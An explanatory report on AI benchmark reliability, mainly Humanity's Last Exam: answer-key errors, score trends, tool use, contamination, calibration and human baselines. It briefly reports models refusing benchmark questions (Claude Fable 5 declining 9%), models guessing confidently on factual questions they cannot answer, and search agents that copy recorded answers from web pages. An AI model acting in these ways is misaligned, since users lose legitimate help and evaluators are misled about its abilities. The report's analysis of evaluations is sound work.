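In the second stage, two outside teams worked independently on the questions that seemed fixable. They corrected the problem first, then the solution, then the answer, and tried to preserve what each question was meant to test. Models suggested further repairs. The internal experts chose one version or combined several, which produced 1,143 repaired questions (46%). They could not settle the remaining 689 (28%) and released them with notes on what kind of specialist might.

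The 27% figure understates how much of HLE was sound, because many of the 1,143 repairs were to the notation or to the worked solution, which has no effect on scores. In computer science, 95% of the defects in problem statements involved notation and formatting. The second stage also covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Engineering, the humanities and the "other" category make up 22% of HLE and probably account for many of the unsettled questions.

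The scores allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the original and repaired versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer.

| Model | HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
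| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and about 10 on the whole exam. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text-only exam. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and both Claude models also give 26%. Some changes only corrected notation, so the share of wrong answer keys should be lower than 26%, which fits reasonably well with the organisers' figure of 15.4%.

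Zhai and colleagues put the average gain on the full exam at 7 to 10 points, but this estimate calls for some caution for two reasons. First, they all work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and benefits if its models look good. The results show no sign of favouritism, however, since Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average. Second, this model and Claude Opus 4.5 have identical scores before the repairs, both on the full exam and on the changed questions, which is a little odd and could be a coincidence or a copying error.

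The use of AI models in the checks is a bigger concern. Experts could take another look at a question that several strong models failed, but a wrong key that the models happened to match could more easily escape notice, so the checks mostly find errors that lower scores. Models also proposed repairs, so a new key may sometimes be the answer that models tend to give rather than the correct one. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the final decisions and that they did not treat agreement among models as proof. However, they also published a prompt that makes a model "the final adjudicator" between competing repairs. Some of the gain may therefore come from changing keys to match the answers that models tend to give.

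Wrong answer keys also distort measurements of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 90% sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which would be zero for a perfectly calibrated model, fell from 45 to 36 on the repaired exam and from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. Part of the overconfidence measured on HLE therefore comes from errors in the exam.

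### What wrong keys do to a score

A simple formula shows how far wrong keys lower a score:

observed score = (1 − r)a + rm

A model's observed score is (1 − r)a + rm, where r is the share of questions with wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key. If r is 18%, a is 90% and m is 5%, the observed score is 0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.05, or about 75%, which is about 15 percentage points below the model's accuracy on the sound questions.

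The table shows the result for several values of r, again with m at 5%. The last column is a ceiling, the score of a model that answers every sound question correctly.

| Share of wrong keys | Score at 90% accuracy | Score at 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 95% |
| 15.4% | 77% | 85% |
| 18% | 75% | 83% |
| 25% | 69% | 76% |
| 29% | 65% | 72% |

If HLE's answer key has as many errors as the organisers' audit suggests, scores on the original 2,500 questions should start to rise more slowly at around 80%, even if models keep improving. A reader who didn't know about the errors could easily mistake the slowdown for a limit of AI.

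The formula also shows that the loss is r(a − m), so it grows as models improve. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports a score of 25.3% for GPT-5, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, GPT-5's accuracy on sound questions would be about 29%, less than four points higher. For a model with 90% accuracy on sound questions, the difference would be 13 points. Even the smaller difference is more than twice the published margin, which covers chance variation but not errors in the key.

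One can also use the formula in reverse to estimate a model's accuracy from its score:

a = (observed score − rm) / (1 − r)

The estimate is only as accurate as the value used for r. The organisers' sample of 300 suggests that r is between 11% and 20%, so an observed score of 75% could mean an accuracy of 84% to 92%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use an equation of the same form for an AI judge that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. They too find that uncertainty about the error rates carries over into the corrected score. They also give the number of randomly chosen items that people need to check in order to estimate a share θ with standard error τ:

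number of checks = θ(1 − θ) / τ²

Experts would have to check roughly 1,300 questions, more than half of HLE, to estimate an error rate of about 15% to within two percentage points (a standard error of about one point). Each check may take hours.

### The FrontierMath audit

An audit of another exam, FrontierMath, suggests that even careful estimates of the error rate can be far too low. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Mathematicians wrote the problems and other mathematicians reviewed them. In November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, cautiously assumed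 an error rate of 10%.

The true error rate was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the new version of June 12 addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

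The first reviewers may have missed so much because it is hard to find a mistake in a solution without solving the problem, and few people can spend days on each one. AI models that can solve most of the problems make this kind of check much easier. The same method might find more errors in HLE than the organisers' audits did, although most HLE questions have shorter solutions with less room for mistakes.

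Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, but the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it, so it is somewhat reassuring that the correction left a competitor in the lead.

If no model could match the recorded answer to any faulty problem, even a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version, so a score like this would have been impossible. In the analysis that assumed a 10% error rate, all the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57% of the problems. The two numbers may be close by coincidence, because a model can sometimes give the recorded answer to a faulty problem. But some of the problems that seemed out of reach for AI at the time were probably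 just faulty.

### When errors change the ranking

The formula gives the difference between two models' scores as

(1 − r)(a₁ − a₂) + r(m₁ − m₂)

If both models match wrong keys equally often, the second term is zero, so the errors shrink the gap between the models but cannot reverse it. This is roughly true of FrontierMath, whose makers designed the problems so that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Because m is close to zero for every model, even an error rate of 42% mostly affects the level of the scores.

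Wrong answer keys can reverse the ranking of two models only if the weaker model matches those keys much more often than the stronger one. Suppose r, the share of wrong keys, is 18%, and one model is two points more accurate on questions with correct keys. The weaker model must then match wrong keys about nine points more often to tie. That might happen if it had seen the exam's answers in training, or had learned the same mistake from the same source as the question's contributor. It could also match a wrong key by guessing, which is more likely on multiple-choice questions.

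Models do seem to differ in this respect on HLE. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original key 20% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 8%. After the repairs, both scored around 50% on these questions, and the gap between them on the full exam fell from 14 points to 10. Claude could have matched more of the original keys without having seen the answers, because some of the keys were right and a stronger model may be better at working out what a badly worded question means. On the full exam, the repairs broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

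In earlier image-recognition benchmarks, the estimated error rate depended even more on how the labels were checked. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had five people check each of those selected for review. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When experts also looked at ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not flagged, the estimate rose to nearly 20%.

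Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models. But on the mislabelled photographs for which people agreed on a better label, the ranking nearly reversed. The large model NASNet fell from 1st to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. One likely explanation is that the large models had learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of these correctable errors rose from about 3% to 9%.

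Developers do not normally train language models on a matching set of HLE questions, so the models have less chance to learn the habits of HLE's contributors. If developers did train on the public questions or close imitations of them, a model could gain points by learning the mistakes in the answers.

Errors can also favour one model if they are more common in some subjects than in others. An exam might be half mathematics and half biology, with wrong answer keys for 10% of the mathematics questions and 30% of the biology questions. If one model is 90% accurate in mathematics and 60% accurate in biology, and another is the reverse, both average 75% on sound questions. But if neither ever matches a wrong key, the first will score 61.5% and the second 58.5%, a difference due entirely to how the errors are distributed. HLE's errors seem to be uneven, since the repairs by Zhai and colleagues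 raised scores on the changed questions most in physics and in biology and medicine.

Small leads on HLE therefore mean little. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 differ by 12 percentage points in how often they match wrong answer keys. That difference is worth about two points on the exam if 15.4% of the keys are wrong, and about three and a half if 29% are. This could account for a lead of one or two points, but not a lead of ten.

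## How fast have scores risen, and what raised them?

HLE scores have risen far too much for wrong answer keys to explain, though such errors can hide a small lead between two models. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. GPT-5 scored 25.3% that August. In Anthropic's April 2026 evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code.

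### Scores without and with tools

A model tested without tools can rely only on what it learned in training and what it can work out while writing its answer. A model with tools can also look up a fact or run a calculation on a computer. The two kinds of score measure different things, and press reports often mix them.

| Period | High score without tools | High score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1, 8.0% | OpenAI Deep Research, 26.6% |
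| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 34.8% | Grok 4 Heavy, 44.4% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 41% | Zoom Federated AI, 53.0% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (updated), 48.4% | Poetiq Meta-System, 55.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 56.8% | Claude Mythos Preview, 64.7% |
| August to October 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 55.5% (text only) | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% |

Most of these figures come from the companies that built the systems. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects developers' own results with tools, including Zoom's. The last figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a rival model that scored 57.2%. For the runs without tools, the summer 2025 score comes from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, the 41% from The Independent, and the 48.4% from Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Scale AI runs its own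 tests without tools. The top score on its leaderboard was 54.8% in December 2026, more than twice the top score of August 2025.

In early 2025, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. With tools, GPT-5.2 Pro scored exactly 50.0% on December 11, and Zoom's system passed that mark with 53.0% on December 29. But Phan and colleagues had tested models without tools, and the best score under that condition was still 41%, so by their own measure the forecast was a few months early.

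Some developers could claim to have passed 50% sooner because they left out the questions with images. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's model that uses extra computation, got 50.7% on the 2,158 text-only questions in July 2025 but 44.4% on all 2,500. If both figures describe the same run, the model answered about 16 of the 342 image questions correctly.

Scores on the original exam have barely moved since April 2026, although models have kept improving on other tests. One reason is probably that some of the exam's official answers are wrong, which limits how high a model can score. Refusals can also lower scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of HLE questions and still scored 53%. The 55.5% in the table, from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, comes from a run in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered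 when Fable 5 refused.

### HLE-Diamond

HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, adopted it in October 2026 in place of the original exam. Each model gets one attempt at each question and no tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
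| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at their highest effort setting. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked third with 60%, and Claude Fable 5.2 later scored about 80%.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on reasoning, so Opus 5.5's lead came entirely from knowledge. The size of that lead depends on how the two halves are weighted, and here they count equally. If 70% of the questions had tested reasoning, Opus 5.5 would have scored 72% and GPT-6 Astra about 70%.

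GPT-6 Astra solves 98% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, according to OpenAI, yet it missed half of the knowledge questions. More time to think is unlikely to help much with a question like the one about the hummingbird's tendons.

The exam's makers describe their corrections most fully for a related version called HLE-Rolling. The Center for AI Safety spent a year correcting it, using internal checks and comments from outside experts, and released an update on September 17, 2026. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. They want researchers to have a version ready when leading models reach what they call the original exam's "noise ceiling", the point where errors in the exam obscure further progress.

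Replacing easy questions lowers scores, and correcting wrong answer keys raises them, so scores on either new version are not directly comparable with scores on the original. This applies, for example, to Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond and Mythos Preview's 56.8% on the original.

### Better models and longer reasoning

Google's 2025 scores allow a rough comparison between the effect of a new model generation and the effect of extra computation. Gemini's Deep Think mode uses much more computation on each question. The standard score for Gemini 3 comes from a leaked Google document, which Kellogg (2025) transcribed in *Bluesky Thread*.

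| | Standard mode | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 37.5% | 41% |

Moving from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 added about 16 points in standard mode. Deep Think added 13 points to Gemini 2.5 but only about 3.5 to Gemini 3. Gemini 3 may have gained less because it already reasoned at length in standard mode, in which case some of the 16 points also came from longer reasoning.

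Anthropic's Sonnet models show a similar rise under Scale AI's test conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 13.7% without tools. Sonnet 5.5 scored 46.1% about a year later, but Scale AI ran it at a very high effort setting. Developers change the training data, the training methods and the typical length of reasoning together, so no one can tell from published scores exactly how much each contributed.

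Companies also sell versions of the same model that use more computation, often under names such as Pro or Heavy. Zoom AI lists scores on the full exam with tools for both versions of six models: Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Each time, the version that used more computation scored between 4.5 and 8 points higher. This is decent evidence that extra computation helps, although the companies don't always explain what else differs between the versions.

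A higher effort setting does not always raise scores noticeably. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5 scored 54.4% at its second-highest effort setting and 54.9% at its highest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* looks at reasoning length more directly. The organisers sorted the answers of six models by the number of tokens each answer used, with each group covering answers about twice as long as the one before. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling:

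accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds as much accuracy as going from 8,000 to 16,000, although the second step uses eight times as many extra tokens. Accuracy followed this pattern up to about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tokens, then fell.

The organisers conclude that a larger reasoning budget is not always best. But the fall in accuracy is weak evidence that long reasoning causes errors, because the models decided how much to write. Models tend to write more when they are stuck on a hard question, so the longest answers may be wrong mainly because the questions were hard. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model the same questions under different token limits.

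### Search and code

Published scores are available for several models both with and without tools. The last column shows the gain from tools as a share of the questions the model missed without them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7% | 28.4% | 14.7 | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 35.2% | 9.9 | 13% |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
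| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (updated) | 48.4% | 53.4% | 5.0 | 10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |

Tools mostly add fewer points for stronger models, but those models also have fewer misses left to correct. Tools reduced misses by about the same proportion for Mythos Preview as for Grok 4. This comparison is rough because the results with and without tools may come from different settings or different organisations.

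These gains are a little surprising, since the organisers had removed the easily searchable questions. But today's agents can keep searching for much longer than the search models of early 2025. Anthropic let Mythos Preview search, open pages and run programs over as many as three million tokens. The model condensed its notes every 50,000 tokens to keep going.

The published scores don't separate the effect of search from the effect of code. Search probably matters more on HLE, since reviewers were supposed to reject questions that were hard only because they needed a large calculation.

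Tools can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by almost eight points on the original exam with tools, but GPT-6 Astra led by four points on HLE-Diamond without them. Tools may be only part of the explanation, because the questions, the testers and possibly the number of refusals also differed. The choice of grader can matter slightly too. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead of o3-mini, and Scale AI warns that graders may disagree on borderline answers, such as how precise a number has to be.

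### Contamination

HLE's questions and answers have been public since early 2025, so a model may have been trained on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. When developers gather training data from the web, they may collect the exam's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. The sample conversations they use to train a model to follow instructions may include similar questions. Some developers may also add test questions on purpose to get a higher score. Even a paraphrase or translation can expose a model to a question, so a search for exact copies in the training data will miss some cases.

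A model with web access can also come across the exam during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this contamination. At the first, an agent looking for the hummingbird bone might get a search result whose address contains the name of the exam. This can draw the agent away from anatomy and towards pages about HLE, though it doesn't reveal the answer. At the second, the agent finds material about the question that narrows down the possible answers. At the third and worst, it finds a page with both the question and the recorded answer, and can copy the number without solving the problem.

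Anthropic blocked known pages about HLE when it tested Mythos Preview with tools. It then used another model to check all the transcripts for answers that seemed to come from such pages, and counted the confirmed cases as wrong. Zoom AI marks the systems whose developers mention some kind of filtering, but warns that blocking one popular website is not enough. OpenAI Deep Research and both versions of Grok 4 have no mark, which means only that Zoom AI found no mention of filtering.

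Contamination has probably raised some scores, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise. A model that had memorised the answer key would repeat the key's mistakes. But when Zhai and colleagues repaired flawed questions, GPT-5.2 scored far higher on them than before, so on many of these it had been giving better answers than the key. This evidence covers models only up to early 2026, and it is little help in judging whether training on similar questions raised scores.

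The organisers' private set could provide a more direct check for memorisation. If a model scored 60% on the public questions and 45% on equally difficult private ones, memorisation would be the most likely explanation. The comparison would not reveal training on imitation questions, which would raise both scores. A small gap could also be due to chance. If the private set had 500 questions and a model scored around 55%, the gap would have to be about five points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

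As of December 2026, Scale AI still reported no scores on the private set. Using the set also carries a risk, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract puzzles, declined to run its private test on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required that it be allowed to keep the questions. HLE's organisers have also published some of their private questions in HLE-Rolling, so those can no longer be used as a hidden test.

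### Confidence and guessing

HLE prompts each model to give its confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. The calibration error measures the gap between these figures and how often the model is right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 50 of its answers, but only 20 of them (40%) are right, a gap of 50 points. It is 60% confident in the other 50, and 25 of them (50%) are right, a gap of 10. The exam's measure squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root:

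√((50² + 10²) / 2) = √1,300 ≈ 36

The plain average of the two gaps would be 30. Squaring gives more weight to the larger gap, which heavily penalizes a model for being very sure and usually wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 8.5% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

Part of the fall in calibration error from above 80 to 50 follows from higher accuracy alone. A model that always states 92% confidence has an error of about 89 when it gets 2.7% of questions right, and about 67 when it gets 25.3% right. GPT-5's error was 50, so its average stated confidence must have been lower than 92%.

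The same reasoning makes the current leader on Scale AI's leaderboard less impressive. Its accuracy is 54.8% and its calibration error is 39, about what one would expect from a model that reported 94% confidence in every answer. The second-place model gets only 46.5% right, but its calibration error is 20, so its confidence is a better guide to whether it is right.

On HLE, a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score. AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 private factual questions from Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and also what the company calls the hallucination rate. This is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20, its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

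The rate still varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In October, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate alone proves little, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. But Opus 5.5 had the highest score on HLE-Diamond in October and still guessed on half of the factual questions it could not answer correctly.

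### How large a lead has to be

Any exam contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. With a different thousand of the same kind, a model would probably get a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. For Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond:

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000) ≈ 2.9 points

GPT-6 Astra's score of 64% has a margin of error of 3.0 points. If the two results were unrelated, the margin for the difference between them would be √(2.9² + 3.0²), or just over four points. Opus 5.5's lead is four points, so chance could just about explain it. The published scores are also rounded to whole percentages, so the gap before rounding could be anywhere from three to five points.

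Opus 5.5 leads by eight points on the knowledge half alone. This exceeds the margin of error for the difference, which is larger here, about six points, because each half has only 500 questions. Some caution is still sensible, since anyone who checks enough subsets of an exam will eventually find a large gap, but the exam's makers chose the division into reasoning and knowledge in advance.

Scale AI uses a stricter rule for its rankings, counting one model as better than another only if their margins of error do not overlap. For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, that would require a gap of almost six points. On the original exam in December 2026, the leader is ahead by this rule, but the rule does not place any of the next five models, which scored from 44.3% to 46.5%, above another.

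These calculations don't take into account that both models answered the same questions. If an exam contains many easy questions, both scores go up and the gap between them changes little. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are evidence of which is better.

An invented breakdown for the two HLE-Diamond scores shows how much this helps:

| | GPT-6 Astra right | GPT-6 Astra wrong |
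|---|---|---|
| **Opus 5.5 right** | 600 | 80 |
| **Opus 5.5 wrong** | 40 | 280 |

Opus 5.5 has 680 correct answers and GPT-6 Astra 640, as in the real results. They differ on 120 questions, and Opus 5.5 wins 80 of those. The margin for the lead is now

1.96 × √(80 + 40 − (80 − 40)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 2.1 points

This is half the earlier margin, and a four-point lead is well outside it. If the successes of two models with these scores were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on about 450 questions. A lead of exactly four points exceeds its margin if they differ on fewer than about 420. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the real number is probably much lower and Opus 5.5's lead is probably real. If the unrounded lead is only three points, they would have to differ on fewer than about 235 for it to exceed its margin.

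Checking this requires each model's result on every question, which developers rarely publish. Stanford's AIMS lab has collected such results for 19 models on 1,792 HLE questions, but 61% of the entries are missing, so two models may have few questions in common. Publishing which questions a model got right and wrong would take a developer almost no effort, and would often settle whether a small lead is real without adding questions to the exam.

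## How would people score on these exams?

Nobody appears to have published a human score for all of HLE. A single expert would probably get about a tenth of the questions right, while a large group of specialists, each answering only the questions in their own field, might get most of them right. People use "human-level" for both results, and for at least two others, so calling a model human-level means little unless the reader knows which people answered which questions.

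### The two human figures for MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human scores for MMLU, and they are 55 points apart. The lower one, 34.5%, comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The workers were not specialists in the subjects. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

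A score of 34.5% gives a *k* of about 13%, so the workers did as well as someone who knew about one answer in eight and guessed the rest. They may also have hurried, as people often do when they are paid by the task.

GPT-3's 43.9% corresponds to a *k* of about 25%, so it had already beaten these workers by a wide margin in 2020.

The higher figure, 89.8%, is an estimate for experts, and nobody took MMLU to produce it. For questions taken from real exams, the researchers used the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile. That score is about 87% on the US Medical Licensing Examination, so they used 87% as the estimate for MMLU's professional medicine questions. Where they had no exam results, they made an educated guess.

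This standard is demanding because it assumes a different top candidate for each subject. A typical doctor would score lower than 87% in medicine and much lower in law. The decimal place also implies too much precision for a figure based partly on guesses. When leading models later passed 90%, they exceeded this estimate, not the measured score of a group of people who had taken the test.

### What people have scored on HLE

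Phan and colleagues describe a gap between models and human experts but don't report testing any people. The main text of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* also refers to an "expert human frontier" without giving a human score.

The organisers' audits came fairly close to producing a human score. Students solved a sample of questions in full, but the organisers did not report how many the students got right. The expert reviewers' disagreement rate of 15.4% does not mean that experts would score about 85%, because contributors could defend their answers, and it is much easier to accept an answer after hearing the argument for it than to find it.

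The closest thing to a human score on HLE covers only 18 questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested ten people without a biology background, including graduates in English, film and psychology. Each HLE question went to one person, who had up to four hours to answer it. The novices scored 27.8%, or five correct answers, when they could use the internet and AI models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored lower with the internet alone.

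The best AI model working alone scored 21.1% on these questions, so the novices' lead amounts to about one question. The sample is so small that their true accuracy could be anywhere from 7% to 48%. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers ended the HLE part of the study early. The result is some evidence of how novices perform with AI, but very little evidence of how experts would perform without it.

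Time is one practical obstacle to a full human score. At an hour per question, HLE would take one person 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. At the four hours that Zhang and colleagues allowed, it would take about five years.

### The claim that experts score 90%

People often claim that human experts score about 90% on HLE. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reported that experts score around 90% "in their respective domains", right after giving Gemini 3 Deep Think's 48.4%. The article gives no source for the figure, and the organisers have described no test of people that could have produced it, so it is best treated as an assumption until a study supports it. It may be a rounded version of the 89.8% estimate for MMLU, or someone may have assumed that experts know their own fields.

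The figure is also hard to reconcile with the errors in the exam. If 15.4% of the recorded answers are wrong, even an expert who made no mistakes would score only about 85%, and less in chemistry and biology. That expert could reach 90% only if no more than about one in ten recorded answers were wrong.

An expert could score higher by making the same mistakes as the person who wrote the question. For example, contributors would score 100% on their own questions if they stood by their answers, because the answer key consists of those answers.

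Even if the 90% figure were right, it would be a poor comparison for Gemini's 48.4%, because it is for experts who each answer questions in their own field, while Gemini answered questions from every field.

### Four meanings of "human-level"

"Human-level" can refer to the score of an average adult, of one expert who takes the whole test, of experts who each answer questions in their own field, or of all experts together. An invented example shows how much these scores can differ on an exam like HLE.

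Suppose an expert gets 85% on the 1% of questions in their speciality, 40% on the 9% in their wider subject, and 5% on everything else:

0.01 × 85% + 0.09 × 40% + 0.90 × 5% = 0.85% + 3.6% + 4.5% ≈ 9%

Half of this score comes from subjects the expert knows almost nothing about, and less than one point comes from their own speciality. Even if the expert got every question in that speciality right, the total would still be about 9%.

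A hundred such experts, each specializing in a different 1% of the exam, would score 85% as a group if each answered only the questions in their own speciality.

| Meaning | Who answers what | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | One ordinary person answers everything | about 5% |
| One expert on the whole test | One specialist answers everything | about 9% |
| Each expert on their own questions | A specialist answers only the 1% in their speciality | 85% |
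| All experts together | A hundred specialists share out the exam | 85% |

The 5% for an average adult is roughly what a person would get by guessing on the multiple-choice questions and leaving the rest blank.

An expert's total score also depends heavily on their field. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, so a mathematician with the same abilities as the expert in the example would score about 20%. An engineer would score about 7%, because engineering makes up only 4%. The mathematician's 20% is probably too high, since a specialist in one branch of mathematics may struggle with questions in another.

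The last two rows of the table agree only because every question has a specialist and the specialists work alone. If the group lacked specialists for 40 of the hundred areas, and colleagues from the wider subject answered those questions with 40% accuracy, its score would fall to 67%. It could also rise. With three specialists in each area, voting on every answer, at least two of the three would be right about 94% of the time:

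0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 94%

This assumes their mistakes are unrelated. In practice, people in the same field tend to miss the same questions, so the real gain would be smaller. The group also gets some help that a model doesn't, because someone has to assign each question to the right member.

If these assumptions are roughly right, GPT-5's 25.3% in August 2025 was already better than any single expert could do. Whether models have overtaken experts as a group is much less clear, because it depends largely on how well specialists do on questions in their own areas, which nobody has measured. If the specialists' 85% refers to questions with correct answer keys, and 15.4% of the keys are wrong, the group would score about 73% on the original exam. The best model score on it so far is about 65%, with tools. On the refined HLE-Diamond, Claude Fable 5.2's score of about 80% would be close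 to the group's 85%, but if the specialists' real accuracy is 70%, the model is already ahead.

### What a sound human baseline needs

A human baseline is the measured score of a specified group of people on the same test as the models, under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the models. Under that rule, a model tested without tools should be compared with people who worked from memory with pen and paper, and a model that can search the web and run code should be compared with people who can do both.

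Even on simple questions, it matters whether people can look things up. One HLE question asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. Few people could answer from memory, but many could probably work it out with a good reference book.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because many of the abilities people need in real life develop fully only in adulthood and usually with formal education. Such a sample suits tests of everyday abilities. On HLE, these adults would probably score so close to guessing that the result would be of little use, and testing specialists is more informative.

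Readers also need to know how the human test was run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why, offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement, and describe how they obtained it.

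*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of short tasks that people find easy, describes its human baseline in unusual detail. Four people tried each of 315 candidate tasks, and nobody tried a task they had written or reviewed. They could use pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no calculator, web search or AI model. They worked at their own pace, with a median time of a minute and a half per task. Another person then checked whether each wrong answer came from the participant's mistake or a flaw in the task.

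On average, a participant got 80.3% of the candidate tasks right. Of the tasks, 79.7% were solved by at least three of the four people and 50.5% by all four. A developer could make a model look better by choosing the lowest of these figures as the human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a reason if the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. MMLU's expert estimate would need such a reason, because it compares a model's average score with the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile.

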